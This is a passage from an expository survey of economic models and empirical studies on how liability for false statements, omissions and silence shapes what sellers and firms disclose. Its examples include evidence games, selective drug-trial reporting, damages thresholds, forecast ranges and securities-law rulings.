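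The manager also prefers the longer of two records when both have the same number of good weeks minus bad weeks. Suppose the weeks were good, bad, good. The last week alone and all three weeks each contain one more good week than bad, but the manager shows all three. A fund that has traded for only one week can't show a three-week record, so fewer poor funds can match it.

### Whether buyers gain by committing to a response

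*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) finds that, under fairly broad conditions, buyers do not gain from trying to extract the hidden results by announcing in advance how they will treat sellers who show nothing.

In their example, a dean wants to pay a professor what he is worth, and the professor wants as much as possible. Half of professors have no evidence and are worth 60 on average. A quarter can prove they are worth 90, and a quarter have evidence that they are worth 30. Those with good evidence show it and get 90. The rest show nothing, and the dean pays them their average value, 50.

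To get the bad evidence, the dean would have to promise at least as much for it as for silence. But professors with bad evidence are worth less than those with none, so paying them at least as much would move both salaries away from what she wants to pay. She could instead threaten to pay only 30 for silence. Professors with bad evidence would then have no reason to hide it, but those with no evidence, half of all professors, would get 30 when they are worth 60. Her average squared error would rise from 150 to 450.

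The result concerns equilibria that are *truth-leaning*, in which senders disclose everything if it costs them nothing and receivers take an unexpected disclosure at face value. It also requires that the sender always wants a higher reward, and that the receiver does better the closer the reward is to a single ideal value, whatever she believes. When either of the last two conditions fails, commitment can help:

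- Hart and colleagues consider a professor worth 30 who would like a salary close to 50, because higher pay brings duties he dislikes. The only other type has no evidence and is worth 60, and the two are equally likely. Without commitment, neither shows anything and both get 45. If the dean promises 30 for bad evidence and 75 for silence, the first professor reveals his evidence, since 30 is closer to 50 than 75 is. The dean now overpays the other by 15, but before she was wrong by 15 about both.
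- Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a receiver who has to guess a number from 1 to 1,000 and gains only if she is exactly right. Senders want a high guess, and all except the one with 1,000 can prove their number. The number 1,000 is twice as likely as any other, so she guesses 1,000 whenever a sender is silent, and nobody discloses. She is right about once in 500 times. If she commits to guessing 0 for silence, everyone who can prove a number does so, and she is almost always right.

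Hart and colleagues apply their result to criminal trials. In the United States, the right to remain silent means a jury may not hold a defendant's silence against him. They argue that courts should let juries do so, as English law does when defendants rely in court on something they failed to mention under questioning. Their model leaves out other reasons for the American rule, such as protecting suspects from pressure to talk.

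Preusser, an economist at the University of Bonn, points out that such results take the mix of seller types as given, so they don't cover a seller that would make a safer product if it expected buyers to punish silence.

### Tests that nobody knows about

Sellers can also gather more evidence in private. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender who runs one public test and may then secretly run others and disclose only the favourable results. In their example, buyers order nothing if the chance that the product is safe is below 1/3, two units if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and three units if it is higher.

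Suppose a product initially has a 20% chance of being safe. The seller's best public test passes every safe product and half of the unsafe ones. Then 60% of all products pass, a third of those are safe, and each product that passes sells two units.

Now suppose some sellers can run a second, private test that shows for certain whether the product is safe. After a public pass, such a seller would show a good result and sell three units, but hide a bad one. Buyers who see only the public pass suspect a hidden failure, so they put the chance that the product is safe below 1/3 and order nothing. If half of sellers can run the second test, buyers will order on a public pass alone only if the public test is strict enough that half of the products passing it are safe, which means only 40% of products pass.

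The ability to run extra tests hurts the seller only if buyers don't know how many it can run. If they know the limit is three, the seller can run three uninformative tests and publish them all, which proves that it has hidden nothing. The problem also doesn't arise if the best public test leaves buyers either sure of danger or confident enough to place the largest order, because further good news would gain the seller nothing.

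Drug companies register some trials in advance but can run others after a drug is on the market. Dai and colleagues give the example of Merck, which delayed releasing data from later trials that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems. According to legal filings they cite, GSK concealed trial evidence that its antidepressant Paxil could cause suicidal thoughts in teenagers. Even when the law required results within a year, only about 41% of trials met the deadline in a study they cite of 4,209 trials with results due in 2018 and 2019.

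### What a law against false statements can reach

Every result on the seller's leaflet is genuine, so misstatement liability doesn't deter the seller from reporting only five passes out of ten tests, however severe the penalty. To deter this, the law must also cover misleading omissions, as Rule 10b-5 does for securities. A court can then consider how readers would understand the leaflet. "It passed five tests" misleads people who assume there were only five, though a seller that prints "selected results" has a better defence. A seller that publishes nothing has told no half-truth, and would be liable only under a duty to disclose, like the one in Dye's models.

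Omissions are also harder to detect than false claims. Someone who doubts a published result can ask the laboratory about it, but readers won't know to ask about a test the leaflet leaves out. Hart and colleagues note that in financial markets, false disclosure is a crime, while withholding is sometimes legal and in other cases practically impossible to detect. Dai and colleagues add that falsification is rarer than hiding or delaying results, and usually carries harsher penalties.

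A law against false statements can still help if the seller has to say how many tests it ran, because a seller that ran ten and says "five" has lied. If hidden tests are discovered often enough for the penalty to deter that lie, sellers that ran only five will gain by saying so, and buyers can give their five passes the full weight of 7.6 to 1. A seller that shows five passes but won't say how many tests it ran will then look like one that ran more.

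## Penalties for staying silent

Whether a duty to disclose makes silence rarer depends on the kind of penalty and on who receives the money.

### Damages that match the overpayment

Dye (2015) adds such a duty to his model of sellers who may have no result to disclose. After the sale, a *fact finder*, such as a reporter or an auditor, investigates every seller that stayed silent. If the seller was hiding a result, the fact finder discovers and reports it with probability d. The fact finder never accuses a seller that had no result. A seller caught hiding a result pays the buyer m times the amount the buyer overpaid.

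Suppose buyers pay 0.4 when a seller stays silent, and the product dm is 0.5. A seller with x = 0.2 gains 0.2 by hiding its result and expects to pay back half of that. A seller with x = 0.38 gains only 0.02, but also expects to pay back half. Both do better by staying silent, because expected damages are always the fraction dm of the gain and can't cancel it while dm is below 1. Dye states as a lemma that a seller that takes the damages into account makes the same choice as one that ignores them, and discloses only if x is above the price buyers pay for silence. The lemma also holds when the seller must refund the overpayment and pay damages on top, as long as the expected total is less than the overpayment.

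What the damages do change is the price of silence. Anyone who buys from a silent seller gets the product plus a chance of compensation, and competing buyers bid up the price accordingly. This is the *insurance effect*. In the running example, the equation for the threshold becomes

p × (1 − dm) × t² + 2 × (1 − p) × t − (1 − p) = 0

With p = 0.75, increasing dm from 0 to 0.5 raises the threshold from 0.333 to 0.387, so the share of informed sellers who disclose falls from 67% to 61%. Buyers now pay a silent seller 0.387, of which 0.335 is for the product and 0.052 is for the possible damages.

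Since only d × m matters, a more diligent fact finder also reduces disclosure. Dye finds that releasing other public information about the product beforehand does not change how often sellers disclose.

As dm approaches 1, the threshold in the example approaches 1/2. Dye notes in a footnote that above 1 the seller discloses bad results and withholds good ones. This happens only because under his formula a seller would then gain by hiding a product worth more than its price. If damages can't be negative, sellers whose product is worth more than the price they'd get by staying silent disclose to get a better price, and those whose product is worth less disclose to escape the damages. Only uninformed sellers stay silent. Raising dm from just below 1 to just above it would therefore cut the share of informed sellers who conceal their results from nearly half to zero.

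Damages that only compensate the buyer never reach that point, because m is then at most 1 and detection is never certain. If the fact finder catches one concealer in four, m has to be above 4.

### What damages can do without more disclosure

These damages move money between sellers but don't benefit buyers on average, since buyers pay for the expected compensation in advance. Ignorant sellers now get 0.387 instead of 0.333, while a seller hiding the worst possible product keeps 0.194 after expected damages, down from 0.333. Ignorant sellers therefore recover part of what they lose to concealers, even though more sellers now conceal.

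Damages for staying silent can also make products better. In an extension of Dye's model, the seller can invest in the product before the sale, and buyers can't see how much it invests. Without damages, a seller that conceals its product's value gains nothing by improving it from 0.1 to 0.2, because buyers pay the same price either way. With dm = 0.5, the improvement reduces the seller's expected damages by 0.05. Averaged over all sellers in the running example, a seller gains about 50% of the value of a small hidden improvement without damages and 60% with them. Dye finds that investment rises with both m and d, although disclosure falls. A regulator that mainly wants safer products might therefore welcome damages that a regulator concerned with public information would reject.

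Dye also considers an entrepreneur who sells part of a firm and keeps the rest. In the model, higher damages lead her to sell more of the firm, even though she owes no damages on the part she keeps. Higher damages raise the price buyers pay when she stays silent, and this gain outweighs the added liability.

### Fixed penalties and costly lawsuits

Proportional damages fail to deter because they shrink along with the gain from hiding, whereas a fixed penalty stays the same. Suppose every concealer expects to lose 0.05 whatever its x, and the money goes to the state. A seller whose result is just below the price of silence would gain less than 0.05 by hiding it, so it discloses. With p = 0.75, this *deterrence effect* lowers the threshold from 0.333 to 0.285.

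*Corporate Non-Disclosure Disputes* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2024) describes a model by Schantl and Wagenhofer in which insurance covers the damages, but a manager who withheld information also suffers a fixed loss of reputation. Another important part of the model is a lawyer who sues only when it is worthwhile for him.

In a version for the running example, x becomes public after the sale. Damages equal the overpayment, with 60% going to the buyers and 40% to the lawyer. A lawsuit costs the lawyer 0.05, and he wins only if the seller knew x, which has a probability of 0.75. He therefore sues only if the overpayment is at least 0.05 / (0.4 × 0.75), or 1/6. A seller that loses in court suffers a personal penalty L. The insurance premium lowers all prices equally, so the figures below leave it out. If L is 0.25, informed sellers fall into four groups:

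| Safety x | What the seller does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 | stays silent, and the lawyer sues | the gain is larger than the penalty |
| 0.15 to 0.23 | discloses | the lawyer would sue, and the penalty is larger than the gain |
| 0.23 to 0.40 | stays silent | the overpayment is too small to justify a lawsuit |
| 0.40 to 1 | discloses | the product is worth more than the price of silence |

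The pattern depends on the size of the penalty:

| Personal penalty L | Results that informed sellers hide | Share of informed sellers who are silent |
|---|---|---|
| no lawsuits | 0 to 0.33 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.39 | 39% |
| 0.25 | 0 to 0.15 and 0.23 to 0.40 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 0.29 to 0.46 | 17% |

A penalty of 0.1 deters nobody, because the lawyer sues only over gains larger than that. Only the insurance effect remains, as in Dye's model. With a penalty of 0.5, sellers disclose good news and very bad news and hide everything in between. The lawyer then has no case worth bringing, and buyers expect no compensation. They still pay 0.46 for a silent seller's product, more than in any other row, because they know it isn't one of the worst.

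The last column can mislead readers who are worried about dangerous products. Sellers hide about as many results with a penalty of 0.25 as they do with no lawsuits, and the hidden results still include the worst ones.

Making lawsuits cheaper strengthens both deterrence and the insurance effect, since the lawyer threatens more concealers and buyers expect more compensation. If the lawyer's cost falls from 0.05 to 0.03, the silent share drops from 32% to 27% when L is 0.25, but rises from 39% to 40% when L is 0.05. If the penalty deters only some sellers, deterrence dominates when lawsuits are already cheap or many sellers are ignorant, while the insurance effect dominates when lawsuits are expensive and nearly all sellers are informed. With few ignorant sellers in the silent group, the price buyers pay silent sellers responds strongly to what the concealers are hiding and what they may have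 to pay. If nearly all sellers are informed and the cost of a lawsuit is moderate, the size of the penalty determines which effect is stronger.

### When silence becomes good news

The higher price of silence in the last row of the table also appears in a model of a firm that can disclose at any time. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) assumes that the firm's value is either high or low and changes at random. The manager sees each change and wants a high share price at every moment. The firm must pay to prove good news but can admit bad news for free. If outsiders discover bad news that the manager was hiding, the manager faces a penalty.

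Suppose a product starts out sound and worth 1, and a permanent defect that makes it worthless arises at a rate of 0.4 a year. Outsiders discover defects at a rate of 0.5 a year, and a manager caught hiding one loses 1.2 on average. Each year of hiding a defect therefore costs the manager 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 in expected penalties and earns the current price. At first the manager hides any defect. Buyers increasingly suspect a defect as the firm stays silent, and after about 1.8 years the price has fallen to 0.6, equal to the yearly expected penalty.

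From that point, in equilibrium, managers with defects admit them at random times, at a rate of 0.5 a year, which is just enough to keep the price of a silent firm at 0.6. If buyers expected managers to admit defects immediately, they would take silence as proof that the product was sound. The price of a silent firm would jump to 1, and hiding a defect would be profitable again.

If proof is expensive enough, the penalty leads managers of sound firms to stop paying to prove that nothing is wrong, because buyers already take silence as a fairly good sign. Marinovic and Varas describe this as litigation risk crowding out good news. Without the penalty, a silent firm's price would keep falling until managers of sound firms paid for proof.

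Marinovic and Varas show that, if the penalty is large enough, the manager's expected income at the start is higher with litigation than without it. Money spent on proof is a pure loss to the firm, as in the earlier model with a disclosure cost, and litigation makes that spending less necessary. The printed warnings in the earlier example raised sellers' average income for the same reason. Marinovic and Varas suggest that strict liability for concealment may be a cheap way to inform a market when proving good news would give away secrets.

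They assume that admitting bad news protects the manager from litigation, but acknowledge that there is no consensus on whether it does in practice. If an admission itself led to lawsuits, the manager would have less reason to make it. Managers also stay silent longer if the firm's value might recover, because they may then never have to disclose the bad news.

Penalties also affect how hard outsiders look for undisclosed information. In 2012 the drug company GSK agreed to pay $3 billion in a US case that included its failure to disclose data on the heart risks of its diabetes drug Avandia. According to Marinovic and Varas, four employees had told the government about two internal studies. The US False Claims Act can give a successful whistle-blower 15% to 25% of what the government recovers.

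When Marinovic and Varas add a whistle-blower who chooses how intensively to investigate, some concealment always remains, just as some false claims did when buyers had to pay for inspections. If the firm's penalty doubles while the whistle-blower's reward stays fixed, their formulas imply that he investigates half as intensively, provided he wasn't already at the limit of his capacity. Once the price has reached the level at which the firm starts admitting bad news, buyers learn of bad news no sooner on average than under the lower penalty, but more of it comes from the firm.

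The model also predicts that firms will release bad news about a patented product mostly near the end of the patent, and that a longer patent will delay it. The patent makes the product valuable until a known date, and firms gain less from hiding its faults as that date approaches. Marinovic and Varas say that, as far as they know, nobody had tested this prediction.

### Firms that can change their policy

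Gietzmann and Ostaszewski also study disclosure over time, but let managers switch between two policies. Managers receive private news at random moments between two compulsory reports. They withhold some of the bad news under a *sparing* policy and publish everything under a *candid* one. A silent firm's price falls steadily while investors believe it is being sparing, but stays level while they believe it is being candid, because they then take silence to mean only that there is no news.

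The model assumes that courts can find out less than in Dye's model, where the fact finder sometimes learns exactly what the seller knew. Shareholders can claim only if the next compulsory report puts the firm's value below the price that its silence had already produced, and they recover a share of the difference. This gives even managers who disclose sparingly a reason to publish very bad news early, since such news suggests that the report will be low enough for a claim.

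Dye's result still holds for a firm that remains sparing. If a full period of silence would lower the price from 1 to 0.60 without damages, it lowers the price only to about 0.77 when shareholders recover half of the difference, so good news has to be better to be worth publishing. But higher damages also make a firm that starts out candid stay candid for longer, and a firm that starts out sparing become candid sooner.

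Gietzmann and Ostaszewski call the range of damages in which more liability brings more disclosure the *legal consistency zone*. In the lower part of the zone, damages are moderate, and raising them shifts firms towards candour enough to increase disclosure overall. In the upper part, firms are candid throughout. Below the zone, raising damages reduces disclosure, as Dye found.

This result depends heavily on the model's assumptions about managers' pay. Managers earn a bonus only while they are candid, and the expected settlement counts against it, so higher damages strengthen an existing reason for candour. Dye's seller has no such bonus, and a firm that rewards its managers only for a high share price may have no legal consistency zone. A court that wanted to set damages within the zone would also have to estimate how often managers receive private news, how much the firm's value fluctuates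 and how managers' pay depends on candour.

Liability can do some good even if it leads no firm to disclose more. In a model by Choi and Spier, which Gietzmann and Ostaszewski summarise, firms with poor projects can raise money by hiding how poor the projects are. As liability increases, more of these firms stop trying to raise money, so fewer wasteful projects go ahead.

### Lawsuits and warnings in company data

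Empirical studies of company disclosures also reach different conclusions. Skinner argued in 1994 that disclosing bad news early can prevent lawsuits, partly because shares then trade at a misleading price for less time. In the same year, Francis, Philbrick and Schipper found that early disclosure made a lawsuit more likely. In Marinovic and Varas's model, such a link could arise even if disclosure doesn't cause lawsuits, because a falling share price raises both the risk of litigation and the rate at which managers disclose bad news.

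Field, Lowry and Shu (2005) tried to separate the effect of litigation risk on disclosure from the effect of disclosure on litigation risk by estimating both together. As Gietzmann and Ostaszewski report, they found that firms at higher risk of litigation were more likely to warn investors about poor earnings. They also found some evidence that early warnings reduced the risk of a lawsuit, and no evidence that warnings provoked lawsuits. This supports the view that disclosure deters lawsuits, but only for earnings, which the firm soon has to report anyway. A bad safety test may stay hidden for years, which makes a penalty for silence much less likely.

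## How liability for false statements produces ranges and vague claims

Liability for false statements can make a seller's claims less precise in two ways. If damages don't fully remove the seller's incentive to mislead, buyers won't believe an exact figure, so the seller can credibly give only a range. Even if buyers trust the seller completely, it may give a wide range to avoid paying damages for an honest mistake. The wording may be the same in both cases, but a higher penalty can narrow the range in the first case by weakening the incentive to mislead, and widen it in the second by making mistakes more expensive.

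### Why damages can leave only ranges credible

Hughes and Sankar (2006) added lawsuits to Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk, in which a biased sender can credibly name only a range. In their version, the sender is a manager who forecasts earnings. A lawsuit harms the manager personally, beyond whatever the law makes him pay. Investors share the damages with their attorneys, so they recover only part of their loss. The manager's interests generally still differ from the investors', so he forecasts a range. He gives an exact figure only if his aversion to litigation and the share of losses that investors recover balance so that their interests align.

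Ma (2020), in *Shareholder Litigation and the Information Content of Management Voluntary Disclosure*, models liability as depending on what shareholders lose by buying at an inflated price. Managers again reveal only a range. Their disclosures become more precise as liability increases up to a certain level, and less precise beyond it. Managers disclose bad news more precisely than good news when liability is low, and less precisely when it is high. Ma had reached the same results in a 2016 doctoral thesis with the same title.

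The running example can reproduce this pattern. The reconstruction below keeps the logic of the published models but uses simpler mathematics than either.

Let x be the seller's best estimate of what its product is worth. The true worth, revealed later, is equally likely to be anywhere from x − 0.5 to x + 0.5. Buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth after hearing the seller's claim. If it proves to be worth less than they paid, the seller loses r for each unit of overpayment. The value of r includes damages and the seller's personal losses, and allows for the chance that nobody sues. For now, suppose buyers receive none of the money. The court looks only at the price and the true worth, so there is no separate penalty for what the seller said.

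If the price rose by 0.01, the seller would gain 0.01 for certain but lose an extra r × 0.01 if the product proved to be worth less than the price. The seller therefore wants the price to rise until the chance of an overpayment is 1/r. With r = 1.8, that chance is 5 in 9, so the seller's preferred price is 0.056 above x. With r = 4, the chance is 1 in 4, so the preferred price is 0.25 below x.

A seller facing r = 1.8 is in the same position as the crane maker with its small upward bias, so buyers can't rely on exact figures and only a few wide ranges are credible.

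At r = 2.25, the seller is tempted to understate. An honest claim would lead to a price that exposes the seller to more risk of damages than it wants, so it would prefer a price 0.056 lower. Buyers therefore can't rely on exact figures here either. The table shows the most informative set of ranges at each level of liability.

| Loss r per unit of overpayment | Price the seller wants | Widths of the ranges, from lowest x to highest | Buyers' average squared error about x |
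|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 0.25 above x | one range covering everything | 0.083 |
| 1.6 | 0.125 above x | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.036 |
| 1.8 | 0.056 above x | 0.11, 0.33, 0.56 | 0.017 |
| 2 | x | exact figures | 0 |
| 2.25 | 0.056 below x | 0.56, 0.33, 0.11 | 0.017 |
| 2.67 | 0.125 below x | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 0.25 below x | one range covering everything | 0.083 |

As in Ma's results, buyers learn more as r rises to 2 and less after that. The widths of the ranges also follow Ma's pattern and, as with the crane maker, are greatest where sellers are tempted to make false claims. When liability is low, sellers are tempted to overstate and bad news is more precise, while high liability tempts them to understate and good news is more precise.

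Damages that only compensate buyers would not make the seller's claims informative here. As in Dye's model of silence, the seller would expect to pay back less than it gained, so r would be below 1 and the seller would want the highest possible price whatever its estimate. Claims become informative only when r exceeds 1.33, so it matters that the manager in Hughes and Sankar's model also suffers a personal cost.

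In the example, sellers give exact figures at r = 2 because each estimate is as likely to prove too high as too low. But a product with a small chance of great success will usually fall short of its expected value, so its seller would still want to understate at r = 2. If products differ in this way, no single level of liability leads every seller to give an exact figure. This may be one reason managers in Ma's model never reveal everything.

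The right level of liability also depends on how much compensation buyers receive. Suppose buyers recover half of any overpayment and lawyers take the other half. Buyers who know x now pay 0.086 more than x, because the purchase includes a possible payout. The seller wants exactly that price when r is about 1.71, so exact figures become credible at a lower level of liability than before. At r = 2, the seller would now understate x. A court that wanted exact forecasts would therefore need to know how much managers fear lawsuits and how much of the damages reaches investors.

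A given penalty distorts a seller's claims more when the seller is less certain of the true worth. If the true worth is never more than 0.1 from the estimate, a seller facing r = 4 wants a price only 0.05 below x, compared with 0.25 in the table.

These results depend on damages being based on the price. In Kartik's model, the penalty depends on the gap between the claim and the truth, and most sellers give exact but inflated figures that buyers can correct. Hughes and Sankar find that managers generally still give ranges when investors don't know the managers' preferences, although under restrictive conditions the outcome can be similar to Kartik's.

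### When an honest sender fears being wrong

An honest sender does not want to move the price but may still expect trouble. Earlier research suggests that managers disclose less after lawsuits over their earnings disclosures. Billings (2021), in *Does litigation change managers’ beliefs about the value of voluntarily disclosing bad news?*, mentions that this may be because managers come to believe even good-faith disclosures will get them into trouble.

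A small example shows what this belief does to precision. Its figures are invented and come from no published model. An engineer estimates how long a boiler will last. Her errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 year, so about two-thirds of her estimates are within a year of the truth. She publishes a range that extends h years on either side of her estimate, where h is the *half-width*. Readers find wide ranges less useful, and each year of half-width costs her 0.1 in lost business. If the boiler's life falls outside the range, she pays a penalty L. Her expected cost is

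0.1 × h + L × (chance that the error exceeds h)

She should widen the range as long as the expected penalty falls by more than 0.1 for each extra year. If φ(h) is the height of the bell curve at h, the best half-width satisfies

2 × L × φ(h) = 0.1

| Penalty L | Best half-width | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.04 years | 4.2% |
| 10 | 2.96 years | 0.3% |
| 100 | 3.66 years | 0.03% |

When L is below about 0.125, the engineer gives her estimate as a single figure and accepts that it will be slightly wrong. Above that level, she gives a range, which widens as L increases. A higher penalty never makes her more precise, because she had no dishonesty to deter.

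A tenfold increase in the penalty adds less than a year to the half-width because large errors are rare on a bell curve. If they were more common, the same increase would widen the range more. For example, under a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation but a sharper peak and fatter tails, the half-width would rise from 1.87 years at L = 1 to 3.50 years at L = 10.

The best range also depends on the form of the penalty. If the engineer pays L for each year by which the boiler's life falls outside the range, her best half-width is 1.64 years at L = 1, which leaves a 10% chance of a miss, and 2.58 years at L = 10, which leaves a 1% chance.

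The people who sue are usually those who paid too much, so a sender mainly fears being too optimistic. Suppose the engineer states a minimum life instead of a range, and faces a fixed penalty L only if the boiler fails before that minimum. If she still loses 0.1 for each year the minimum is below her estimate, she sets it 1.66 years below when L = 1 and 2.72 years below when L = 10. Someone who reads "at least 10 years" as her best guess will underestimate how long the boiler is likely to last.

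A reader who understands the engineer's position can recover her estimate by taking the middle of her range, whatever the penalty. Buyers can't do this with a seller whose interests differ from theirs. At r = 1.8 in the earlier table, sellers with estimates of 0.5 and 0.95 send the same message, so even expert buyers can't tell them apart.

Readers who don't know the penalty can't tell from the engineer's range how sure she was, because a wide range can reflect either a high penalty or an uncertain estimate. An engineer who faces a penalty of 1 and whose errors are about 1.7 times as large would publish almost the same range as the original engineer facing a penalty of 10.

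### From ranges to boilerplate

A range is still a definite claim that events can prove wrong. Senders who fear liability can choose other kinds of imprecise wording, some of which are much harder to prove false.

| Kind of wording | Example | What would show that it was false |
|---|---|---|
| Range | "This boiler will last 10 to 14 years." | the boiler fails after 8 years |
| Hedge | "We believe this boiler could last 12 years." | proof that the maker did not believe it, or hid facts about its basis |
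| Unfalsifiable wording | "We build boilers to last." | nothing |
| Boilerplate | "Any boiler may fail earlier than expected." | nothing, and every maker can print it |

A hedge turns a claim about the product into a claim about the speaker's state of mind. Badawi and Baker (2026), in *Fact, Opinion, and the Function of Securities Law*, explain how American courts have treated such claims in the documents companies file when they sell shares to the public. Until 2015, federal appeals courts disagreed. The Sixth Circuit held companies liable for any material untrue statement, however they phrased it. The Second and Ninth Circuits required investors to prove both that an opinion was false and that the speaker did not believe it.

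The Supreme Court held in a case about the company Omnicare that investors can sue over an opinion if the speaker did not hold it, if it contains a false statement of fact, or if it leaves out material facts about what the speaker knew or had investigated. The third ground makes hedging less safe. A maker that says "we believe this boiler could last 12 years" without having tested one may be liable even if the belief is sincere.

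Hedges can be informative when makers use them selectively. If a maker says "we believe" only when it is unsure, buyers can tell which claims it doubts. They lose that information once its lawyers add the phrase to every sentence.

Unfalsifiable wording goes further than a range, because no outcome would contradict it. Wang gives an example in *How Does the Legal Environment Shape Qualitative Disclosure?* (2020). The computer maker Silicon Graphics had forecast revenue growth of about 45% for its 1996 financial year, but growth in the first quarter was 33%. In its report for that quarter, the company described "strong demand" across its products and said that a new line of machines had begun to ship in volume. In January 1996 it confirmed that growth would be much lower than expected, and its shares, which had once reached almost $45, fell to about $21. Shareholders sued within the month.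 Anyone could in principle check the shipping claim, but it is hard to say what level of sales would have made "strong demand" false.

The engineer's example shows how a higher penalty can push a sender from ranges to this kind of wording. Suppose she could also say just "built to last". No failure could disprove this slogan, but using it would lose her 0.3 in trust. At L = 1, her total loss from her best range is 0.25, so she publishes the range. At L = 10, that loss rises to 0.33, so she uses the slogan. She switches when L is a little above 4. Beyond that point, she makes no false statements but also gives no information.

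Boilerplate is standard text that a sender would print whatever it knew. Because it is equally likely in every state, it gives a Bayesian reader no reason to change her mind, even if it is true and alarming. US law still gives companies a reason to write warnings. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, a company is not liable for a forward-looking statement if "meaningful cautionary statements" accompany it. Marwaha (2023) argues in *Essays on Risk Factor Disclosures* that companies seek this protection by writing extensive warnings in the risk section of their annual reports.

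Such warnings may protect the company better than its investors. Asay and Hales ran experiments with legal disclaimers in company announcements and concluded that the disclaimers do little to protect investors from the harm of relying too heavily on forward-looking statements, according to Governance Intelligence's *Report raises concerns over legal disclaimers*.

### Good news in figures, bad news in words

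If liability affects precision, good and bad news may come in different forms. In *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News*, Skinner (1994) studied 93 randomly chosen NASDAQ companies from 1981 to 1990. They volunteered information about their earnings about once for every ten quarterly announcements. They tended to disclose good news as a figure or a range for the year's earnings per share, and bad news as a description of the current quarter in words.

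Trueman (1997) offers a model that fits this pattern. In it, managers with a legal duty to disclose release good news and very bad news and withhold what lies between, much like the sellers facing a large personal penalty in the model of lawyers and lawsuits. The model also predicts that the good news will be more precise. Trueman cites Skinner's paper, so the match shows that liability could explain a pattern that was already known, but it isn't a new test of the prediction.

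Ma's model would also produce Skinner's pattern if liability in the 1980s was high enough to make managers wary of overpricing, but it predicts the reverse if liability was low. The disclosures Skinner studied also covered different subjects. A manager may know that the current quarter is going badly before the accounts can show how badly, and would then have no figure to give even without the threat of a lawsuit.

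### When lawsuits became harder to win

Companies that face many lawsuits differ in other ways from companies that face few, so comparing the two groups can mislead. The Silicon Graphics case gave researchers a better opportunity. In July 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, ruled that shareholders must show that a company had been "deliberately reckless". Other circuits required only recklessness. The ruling came as a surprise because the court had a reputation for favouring plaintiffs, but the three judges drawn for the case included two of its most conservative members. According to figures from Crane and Koch, cited by Wang, new class actions in the Ninth Circuit fell by 43% between the first and second halves of 1999, while they rose by 14% elsewhere.

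*Shareholder Litigation Risk and Readability of Corporate Financial Disclosures* (Ganguly, Ganguly and colleagues, 2019) found that after the threat of shareholder lawsuits fell in the Ninth Circuit, companies there wrote significantly more readable financial disclosures than similar companies elsewhere. The result held under different measures of complexity and in a second natural experiment. This suggests that the threat of lawsuits had been making company reports harder to read.

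Wang studied the same ruling in more detail, comparing annual reports from 582 companies in the Ninth Circuit with those of 2,013 companies elsewhere. The comparison covers the four years before 1999 and the four years after it. Relative to the other companies, those in the Ninth Circuit changed as follows:

| Feature of the annual report | Change after the ruling |
|---|---|
| Number of words | down 2.1% |
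| Amount of numerical information | up 2.4% |
| Readability | better, by about 9% of the gap between the top and bottom quarters of reports |
| Words expressing uncertainty, such as "approximate" | no detectable change |

Wang concludes that companies replaced vague information with precise information when they had less to fear from liability. One would expect this shift from words to numbers if liability had been making honest managers cautious. The shift also fits Ma's model if liability had been above the level that produces the most precise disclosures.

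The changes are small, though, and the fall in the number of words is statistically significant in only one of Wang's two main calculations. The count of numerals also includes dates, so it only roughly measures how precisely a company describes its business. Many companies in the Ninth Circuit were technology firms, and the dot-com boom collapsed in the years after the ruling. Wang tested whether the collapse explains the results and thinks it unlikely.

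Companies that report more numbers don't necessarily report more accurate ones. Wang found that the tone of the reports became less artificially upbeat after the ruling, but two other studies, by Hopkins and by Huang and co-authors, found that companies in the Ninth Circuit began to manipulate their earnings more. Wang suggests that managers may have replaced upbeat language with flattering numbers. However, analysts' forecasts became more accurate, so the reports as a whole seem to have become somewhat more useful.

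### What investors pay for definite wording

Badawi and Baker trained a language model to sort sentences into facts, which someone could verify, and opinions, which describe a state of mind. They also counted sentences with "may" or "could" as opinions, because such sentences rarely support a lawsuit. They then applied the model to 17,276 annual reports from 2007 to 2021.

When a company increased the proportion of facts in its risk section, its stock tended to do better than the market over the following weeks, but investors were more likely to sue it. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with an extra return of about 0.4 percentage points by 20 trading days after publication, and a rise of about 0.5 percentage points in the chance of a class action within two years. Changing the number of facts in the section where managers discuss results had no clear effect on returns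 or lawsuits, perhaps because over 90% of the sentences there are already factual.

As in the engineer's example, readers reward definite claims, but those claims are riskier to make. The link to lawsuits is a correlation, however. Badawi and Baker counted all securities class actions against each company, whether or not they concerned the sentences that had changed. A company may also write more factually about its risks because some of them have started to materialise, and those problems alone could lead to a lawsuit.

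Their second test compared opinions in 2,229 prospectuses (the documents companies publish before first selling shares to the public) issued before and after the Omnicare ruling. The later ones contained more opinions. A simple theory of legal caution would predict fewer, because the ruling made opinions easier to sue over for most of these companies. But risk sections in annual reports had been shifting towards opinion since 2007, and the test had no comparison group that the ruling didn't affect, so the increase may have had nothing to do with Omnicare.

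Investors' reactions are more informative. Before the ruling, companies with more factual risk sections saw smaller jumps in their share price on the first day of trading, which suggests that investors had been less uncertain about what the shares were worth. After the ruling, this relationship largely disappeared. Badawi and Baker argue that investors gave less weight to the difference between fact and opinion once a company could be liable for either. If so, investors had valued definite statements partly because companies risked liability by making them.

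### Why the findings conflict

Other research finds that fear of lawsuits makes writing clearer. In *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, Nelson and Pritchard (2007) studied the warnings that companies attached to forward-looking statements to qualify for protection under the 1995 law. Companies at greater risk of being sued gave more warnings, changed them more from year to year and wrote them in more readable language.

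Wang, who reached the opposite conclusion about readability, argues that Nelson and Pritchard's measure of risk may reflect other company traits that also affect how companies write. The Ninth Circuit studies avoid most of that problem because they rely on a surprise court ruling, so they give stronger evidence of cause and effect.

But the studies also looked at different text. The 1995 law protects a company only if its warnings are meaningful, so a company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to make them clear and specific. That reason doesn't apply to the rest of the annual report, where lawyers' complicated wording may offer some protection. Litigation risk could therefore make the warnings easier to read while making the report as a whole harder to read.

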